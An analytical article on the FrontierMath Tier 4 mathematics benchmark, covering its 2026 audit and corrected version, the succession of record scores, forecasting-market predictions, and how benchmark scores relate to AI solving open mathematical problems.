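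One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 did better in the second test, through luck or different settings, and solved some sound problems it had missed in the first. The other is that the corrected problems tended to be ones GPT-5.5 could solve. If GPT-5.5 helped to find the errors, it would have been most likely to find them in problems where it had the right answer and the one on file was different. Epoch could test this by publishing GPT-5.5's results separately for the 12 corrected problems and the 29 unchanged ones.

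### Could a model-led audit favor models?

An auditor who looks for errors by comparing answers will mostly find the ones that denied models credit, and will tend to miss cases where a model got credit for a wrong answer, because in those cases the model's answer matches the key. This could leave the scores somewhat too high even if mathematicians judged every flag perfectly, unless they also checked the problems that no model had flagged. 量子位's brief description doesn't make clear whether they did.

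This bias is probably small. With answers this long, a wrong answer from a model will hardly ever match a wrong answer on file by accident. The model and the author would have to make the same mistake, which can happen when a false assumption looks natural but shouldn't be common.

A worse possibility is that a model's argument persuaded the reviewers to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Language models can write convincing arguments for false claims, and few people are qualified to check a Tier 4 problem. The results of Google's system are some reassurance, because it isn't one of the models named as auditors and it was marked correct on eight more problems in version 2 than in version 1. If its version 1 credit came only from sound problems and it solved at least six of the corrected ones, at most two of the extra eight could have been sound problems that it missed the first time.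 Nobody has published that breakdown.

If most of the eight were corrected problems, a system from a third company independently reached the new answers, which would be very unlikely if those answers were wrong.

Epoch AI also reports that the rankings on version 2 are similar to the old ones. In the table above, the only change is that GPT-5.5 moves ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. Stable rankings are good evidence that the audit didn't strongly favor one company. But favoring AI models in general would raise all the scores together and leave the order unchanged, so the rankings are little help in detecting that kind of bias.

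The seven removed problems also leave some doubt, since Epoch's log doesn't include reasons for the individual removals. If some of them were sound but too hard for anyone to verify, dropping them made the set easier. But even counting all seven as failures, GPT-5.2 Pro would still have 19 of 48, or 40%, nine percentage points above the score that set the record in January.

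## How long did the record last?

GPT-5.2 Pro held the record for about six weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro beat it in early March 2026 with 38%, and a model scored 100% on the corrected problem set at the end of September. The table lists each new top score of 2026. Google's AI co-mathematician appears twice because it led when the benchmark version changed.

| Date | Model or system | Score | Version | Who ran the test |
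|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) | v1 | Epoch AI, by hand |
| early March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% (18 of 48) | v1 | Epoch AI |
| 24 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% (19 of 48) | v1 | probably Epoch AI |
| May | AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | v1 | Epoch AI, by hand |
| June | AI co-mathematician | 76% (31 of 41) | v2 | second-hand figure |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (36 of 41) | v2 | Epoch AI |
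| 30 August | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40 of 41) | v2 | Epoch AI |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | v2 | Epoch AI |

The last two dates are the days Epoch started the runs, according to a copy of its data file on the website LLM Reference. The site doesn't list who tested GPT-5.5 Pro, but it was probably Epoch, because the listed score of 39.6% is 19 out of 48 and only Epoch has all 48 private problems.

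OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 97.6% for that model. This figure probably comes from the same test rather than an independent one, since OpenAI isn't supposed to have the held-out problems it would need to run the whole set itself.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 100% may be 41 out of 41 problems or 40 out of 40. Two other models that Epoch tested in late September scored exactly 95.0% and 90.0%, which is possible with 40 problems but not 41, so one problem apparently went unscored in those runs.

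Epoch has since tested newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% in a run that began on 13 October, and Mistral Large 4 scored 27% in a run that began the day before. A later model can at most equal the record.

### How the lead changed hands

GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro were the first two models to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, but neither was clearly better at these problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, three more than GPT-5.2 Pro. Even in the most favorable case, where those 18 include all 15 that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, the difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.25). GPT-5.5 Pro solved one more problem than GPT-5.4 Pro.

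Google's system made a larger gain in May, scoring 48%. AgentWiki lists 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single Google model, which suggests that much of the system's score came from how it organizes its work and how long it could run.

Anthropic took the lead in June. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, both in Epoch's standard scaffold at maximum effort. Fable 5 stayed ahead through the summer, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.2% in OpenAI's table. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Fable 5, which is one problem more than The Decoder's figure and may come from another run.

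GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch started its run of the model four days earlier. The score comes from the medium effort setting. LLM Reference picks each model's best result from Epoch's file, so if Epoch also tested the higher settings, the model scored no better on them.

### The last unsolved problem

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, models had collectively solved only three of its problems. According to 量子位, even those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. The number of problems solved by at least one model had risen to eight before Epoch's October runs, and it reached 17 after the GPT-5.2 Pro test and 20 in March 2026. By September only one problem in the corrected set remained unsolved, and on 12 September 量子位 reported that Astra had solved it.

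Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote that problem. In January he had said that the solutions to two of his other problems used numerical shortcuts. This time, he said the model's solution was quite close to his own. He added that he was now hard to surprise, because Astra had produced so many other mathematical results.

Pantone had seen the earlier shortcuts, so he was well placed to notice a change. But the change may be due to the problem as much as the model. A problem with an easy numerical shortcut would probably have been solved sooner, so the last one left was likely one that a model had to solve more or less as the author intended.

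No model had yet scored 100% when Astra solved Pantone's problem. A score comes from one run of one model, while the solved-ever count combines every run of every model. Astra missed one problem in its 97.6% run. Either another model had already solved that problem, or it was Pantone's problem and Astra solved it in a different attempt.

A simplified example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 41 problems, independently of the others. It will solve about 37 in a typical run. The chance of a perfect run is

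0.9⁴¹ ≈ 1.3%

After three runs, the chance that it has solved every problem at least once is

(1 − 0.1³)⁴¹ ≈ 96%

So a set can be completely "solved" in this sense by a model that still gets about four problems wrong every time.

GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score of 41 out of 41 came 17 days after the report about Pantone's problem. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 91% to 100%, so the result doesn't prove that the model would always get everything right. It does offer some reassurance about the audit, because the model would have lost a point wherever the answer on file was wrong, unless it had made the same mistake.

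### Measuring the rise within version 2

The top score in the table rises from 48% in May to 88% in June, mostly because the problem set changed. On v2, Google's system scored 76% and Fable 5 scored 88%, a difference of five problems.

Lists that mix v1 and v2 scores are easy to find. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh with its v1 score of 39.6%, just below Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, which has 46.3% on v2. If GPT-5.5 Pro's 19 correct answers were all to sound problems, it solved about two-thirds of the 29 sound problems and probably belongs three places higher. The Decoder compared Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, which must have been a v1 score if Epoch published it at the time. The improvement is very large on either version, but the exact difference between those two scores means little.

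Fair comparisons are possible because Epoch went back and tested older models on the new set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces its announcement that it had done this for a selection of notable models and would soon add the GPT Pro models. The number of problems missed is the clearest way to follow the rise, since the percentages had little room left to grow:

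| Model or system | Solved on v2 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 8 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 19 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 24 | 17 |
| AI co-mathematician | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 1 |

A perfect score on v2 came a little over eight months after Epoch's January report and was 54 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

The largest step in this table is from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, which makes the January result look more important than it does on v1. The step is this large partly because the table leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, which came out between the two and has no v2 score.

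### Saturation at the top

OpenAI wrote at Astra's launch that the model "saturates" Tier 4, and by 12 September Epoch AI had also called the set saturated. If GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems, its results differ from another model's only on the problems the other model missed. Claude Fable 5.1 missed five, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. A model has to miss at least six before the difference from a perfect score is statistically significant.

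The order of the top few models is therefore weak evidence of which is strongest. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, one point below Astra on a broader index of benchmarks, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. Comparing the leaders in mathematics requires other tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra set a record on an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and it scored only 3% on the 68 open problems of Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

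Tier 4 still separates weaker models. Qwen3.8-max solved 19 problems in August, exactly as many as GPT-5.2 Pro solves on v2. Other models were far behind, and some updates did worse than the versions before them:

| Earlier version | Solved of 41 | Later version | Solved of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 19 | Qwen3.8-max-0902 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | Grok 4.7 | 7 |

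Some of these drops may be real losses of ability, since a developer can make a model slightly worse at mathematics while making it faster or better at something else. Chance probably contributed too. The drops are about as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's six-problem lead over Gemini 3 Pro in January, which is a good reason not to read too much into a gap of that size between two models.

### What forecasters expected

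Traders on Manifold predicted the best Tier 4 score of 2025 reasonably well, depending on which score one counts. On 30 October they gave a 50% chance that it would be between 10% and 20%, and by 13 December they had raised this to 61%. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% falls in that range.

But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and some result for it seems to have been public by the 31st. The 29.2% in Ullah's list would fall in the next range, which traders gave a 22% chance. The corrected score of 31% would fall in the range after that, which they gave a 5% chance.

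They were much further off for 2026. These are the odds from Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a month after the GPT-5.2 Pro record and again in May:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Odds on 23 February | Odds on 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60% to 70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70% to 80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80% to 90% | 9% | 12% |
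| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

Astra reached the top range four months before the deadline. The market's rules require using the updated problem set if it is comparably difficult, so the top range should win. Eli Lifland, who has the final say, can still disqualify a score, for example if the AI system had an unfair advantage over humans.

The traders started from scores that were too low. They saw a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, whose score on the corrected set was 59%. Google's system, tested that same month, scored 76%, above the range they thought most likely for December. Epoch announced the errors on 11 May, two days after the second set of odds. A score of 90% would have been almost impossible on the uncorrected set.

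The May odds imply a median forecast of about 68%, or 30 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score at the time. Adding the same 30 points to the model's v2 score gives 89%. By this rough estimate, the errors account for about 21 points of the 32-point miss, and unexpectedly fast progress accounts for the other 11. A forecaster who knew the true scores might not have expected the same rise, but the traders were less wrong about the pace of progress than the table suggests.

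By 16 June, four days after Epoch released v2, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 98.9% chance that the top score would reach 80% during the year, which Fable 5 had already done. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered scores before September 2026, but the site annulled the Tier 4 part, so that forecast has no official outcome.

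Epoch AI once said on its page of sample problems that some problems might take AI decades to solve, but the last one was solved after 14 months. In October 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that the models of the time would level off below 70% on FrontierMath, however many attempts they had. That estimate covered only those models, so later models' results don't contradict it, but the undetected errors probably made it too low.

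## What did the score say about research mathematics?

GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 31% showed that an AI model could apply known mathematics to some very hard problems, but it was much weaker evidence that the model could solve problems nobody had solved. Four days after reporting the record, Epoch AI published a set of unsolved problems on which GPT-5.2 Pro showed little promise. But in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

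### The claims and doubts of January 2026

OpenAI made the strongest case for the benchmark in December 2025, when it wrote that gains on FrontierMath came from general abilities that "carry directly into scientific workflows", including coding, data analysis and experimental design.

Its main example was an open question in statistics about whether predictions always improve, on average, as a method gets more data. Earlier researchers had found surprisingly simple cases where they get worse. Nobody knew whether this could happen in the simplest textbook case, where the data follow a bell curve with a known center and an unknown width. GPT-5.2 Pro proved that predictions can't get worse on average in that case. According to OpenAI, the researchers gave the model no outline or intermediate steps, then checked the proof with outside experts. OpenAI also cautioned that such systems "are not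 independent researchers" and may rely on unstated assumptions.

GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an open problem more than a month before Epoch reported its Tier 4 record. But OpenAI chose this example, and one success doesn't show how often the model fails.

In January 2026, Terence Tao was following AI attempts on the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed more than a thousand, and his main concern was the failures. On 4 January, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for number 728, and another AI tool, Aristotle, translated it into the proof language Lean and fixed some minor errors. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Tao considered the problem solved "more or less autonomously". He also warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tries it. Within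 days, mathematicians noticed that the proof's methods were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance.

On 17 January Tao (2026) praised a new database that recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones. In it, the models' success rate on Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two". With over 600 problems open, that still meant a fair number of solutions, but nearly all were to easy problems, and Tao saw no sign yet that the median problem was within reach. He had also noticed that the more of the work AI did by itself, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. Still, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, he called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for number 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

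Tao wrote all this before Epoch announced the Tier 4 record, and none of it is about FrontierMath. The Decoder put his caution next to the 31% score, which could suggest that he was commenting on it.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, published on 29 January, that benchmarks like FrontierMath mainly measure knowledge. A human who gets stuck often has to conjecture an intermediate result and then prove it, whereas a model may remember the result. Litt thought that any human who could match a model's FrontierMath score would probably be a very successful researcher, but that the models clearly weren't.

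When an interviewer suggested that models might saturate FrontierMath by the end of the following year, Litt said this was "not relevant" to what he most wanted them to do, which was to search for interesting new mathematical objects. He also predicted that AI alone would not solve any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within ten years.

### Known answers and open problems

Every Tier 4 problem already has a known solution, so known methods must be enough. Litt pointed out that the people who write benchmark problems are busy and tend to choose something they already know how to do. With an open problem, the statement may be false, or a proof may need ideas that don't exist yet.

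A Tier 4 problem asks for one exact object, which a model can sometimes find with a numerical shortcut. Most open problems instead ask whether a general statement is true. Anyone can guess yes or no, so nearly all the value is in the proof.

Erdős's problem number 1, which dates from 1931, is a good example. Every selection from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same property, but their largest is 8 instead of 7. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* numbers with this property. He conjectured that it can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large *n* is. Powers of two give a fraction of one-half, and the best construction before 2026 gave about 0.22.

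A benchmark could ask how small the largest number in a set of four can be. The answer is 7, and a computer can find it by trying every set. Such a search can't settle the conjecture, which covers infinitely many values of *n*. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture false by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. Its proof doesn't show how large *n* has to be, so it gave no new number to enter in a grading program.

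Some open problems are no harder than Tier 4 problems. Litt said that in some specialized areas only about ten people understand the terms in a problem, so an easy problem may stay open because none of them has had time for it. He rated the open problems that AI had solved by then at about the level of an easy or medium International Mathematical Olympiad problem. A fair test therefore has to use open problems that mathematicians have seriously tried to solve.

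### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems on 27 January 2026 with 14 unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have never found one. The contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged from one week to ten years.

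Epoch AI used the models' web apps to test GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the problems. Both could generally solve "warm-up" versions, which had known solutions. On the open versions, they sometimes used optimization to look for an answer when the problem probably needed a new concept. At other times they identified the problem as open and gave up.

The difference between the models' results on the warm-ups and on the open problems is the most direct evidence of what the January score meant. The two sets covered the same subjects and had similar instructions, so unfamiliar terms can't explain the difference. However, Epoch used only simple prompts and thought the models might do better with much more time.

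Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that in March Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. He and Paul Larson had posed the problem as a conjecture in 2019 and had failed several times to prove it. Epoch rated the problem "moderately interesting", the lowest of its four categories of importance, and Brian planned to publish the result.

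Epoch then found that GPT-5.4 (xhigh), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve the open problem at least some of the time. On version 1 of Tier 4, GPT-5.4 had scored 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 19%, both below GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%. A model therefore didn't need a record Tier 4 score to solve an open problem. People's repeated attempts and the better scaffold Epoch had built for the purpose may have mattered more.

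Open Problems can't give a success rate comparable with a Tier 4 score. Epoch AI removes a problem once someone has solved it, and its *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Each problem also needs a program to check answers, which favors questions that ask for a concrete object, and AI may be unusually good at those. OpenAI is the only company to have bought access to the checking programs, but this time Epoch owns the benchmark.

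### Proofs that people check

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, required AI systems to write full proofs but did not use unsolved problems. Its contributors had already solved the problems and had never published the solutions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty expert referees in the second round reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them.

Howlett (2026) reported the results on 10 June in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It used the same model but could consult a "council" of others, including Claude and Gemini, when that model got stuck. The totals are uncertain because the referees accepted proofs with minor, fixable flaws, and a few proofs were borderline.

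Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, since five out of ten is consistent with a true success rate between about 24% and 76%. Still, the results suggest that the abilities Tier 4 measures are also useful for writing proofs. The systems were good at finding obscure papers and trying standard methods in new settings. In one case, an AI completed an approach that the problem's authors had considered too tedious to pursue.

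The systems also produced a lot of worthless text. A wrong answer on Tier 4 just earns no point, but in research someone has to read the wrong proof. Litt had counted 12 or 13 papers about the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem, that appeared online in September and October 2025. All but one were nonsense, and he was fairly sure from the style that language models had written them. He had to read the worst one to the middle to be certain.

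### Proofs that a computer checks

FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, uses open problems and requires full proofs. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so no referee is needed. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours. It can't use the internet, but it has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

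GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models solved none, although all of them did well on version 2 of Tier 4:

| Model | Tier 4 (v2) | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 0 of 68 |

A lead of two problems could easily be luck. But Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and these make luck an unlikely explanation:

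| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. Astra could evidently solve problems that the others couldn't, or could solve only rarely.

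Solving 3% of Bloom's selection is a much greater achievement than the success rate of one or two percent that Tao had cited in January. Tao's figure covered Erdős problems in general, and most of the solved ones were easy, while Bloom's selection is roughly the hardest and most interesting tenth.

Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers the score. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite. A model with a correct idea could use up its $300 proving known theorems in Lean.

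### How a 3% score fits with famous proofs

Some of the year's successes were far more impressive than a score of 3% suggests. In his 1946 unit distance conjecture, Erdős proposed that a regular grid is essentially the best way to arrange dots on a page so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* explains that the OpenAI model found less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, discovered with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. On 1 August OpenAI announced new results on ten more problems.

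In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems, but it soon withdrew some of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Scientific American article of 20 November, which reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers.

Each of these successes shows that AI can solve at least one such problem, whereas the 3% Erdős score estimates how often a particular model solves a problem that someone else chose, with a fixed budget and no help. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture he gave in July, Tao writes that announcements of AI successes usually leave the failures, the cost, the human help and the earlier literature unclear.

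Rare successes can look routine when failures go unreported. If a company tries 500 hard problems with a model that has a 3% chance of solving each, it can expect about 15 solutions. If it announces only those, the public sees 15 breakthroughs and none of the 485 failures. Similarly, we can't calculate a success rate from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried.

The score depends on the budget because some problems are only slightly too expensive to solve. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three out of 68. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which a company could easily afford for a famous result.

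More attempts by the same model don't always help, though. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, between two and five at each, and solved none. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Astra had not solved twelve of those 17 in Epoch's tests, and at least five of the twelve must be among the 56 it had tried repeatedly. Whoever solved them had a stronger model, a better method, more computation or good human ideas. As Tao points out, it is hard to tell from outside which of these made the difference.

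Human help is hardest to judge for the most famous result. A mathematician who chooses a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis and rejects bad drafts may contribute a great deal without writing a line of the proof. The proof therefore doesn't show what the AI would have done alone, though it is no less valuable.

The role of earlier literature is easier to limit with really open problems, since they have no known solution to copy. A model may still solve one by combining known ideas, as human mathematicians often do, or by making a small change to an old method. Known methods are enough to solve every Tier 4 problem, so even a perfect score can't show whether a model can go beyond them.

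### What 31% predicted

The January score was a reasonable sign of the direction of progress. As models improved on Tier 4, they also got better at open problems, and the first model to solve any of Bloom's 68 problems also had the highest Tier 4 score at the time. This somewhat supports OpenAI's view that the benchmark reflects more than a narrow skill.

The score doesn't support the stronger claim that these abilities carry "directly" into other work. According to Epoch AI, Astra was still behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering in September, despite its lead in mathematics. Mathematicians' use of AI also came later than the benchmark gains. In April 2026, three months after the record, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI, compared with 25% in August. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using it.

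The score was a poor guide to how often a model would solve open problems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, or about 46% after the corrections, at a time when AI was solving one or two percent of Erdős problems. Eight months later, models that scored between 72.5% and 88% solved none of Bloom's problems.

The score was no better as a guide to timing. Litt was largely right about what FrontierMath measured, but he overestimated how long AI would take to do what it didn't measure. In a July 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The Anthropic mathematician announced one 16 months later. Litt's prediction about the Millennium problems may still hold, since it was about AI working by itself.

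Litt changed his mind on a related question soon after the interview. In 2025 he had bet Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best of 2025 at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February he expected to lose. According to Nature, he also found a later AI solution, to Erdős problem 1196, "reasonably interesting", which he had not said of the earlier ones. Other mathematicians changed their views just as quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

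All of these tests, including Tier 4 and Bloom's problems, leave out a large part of research, because each gives the model a question that a mathematician has already chosen. Litt has written that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. In the January interview, he said he would be impressed if a model came up with an interesting new definition or conjecture, or developed a theory, which models are not asked to do in these tests.
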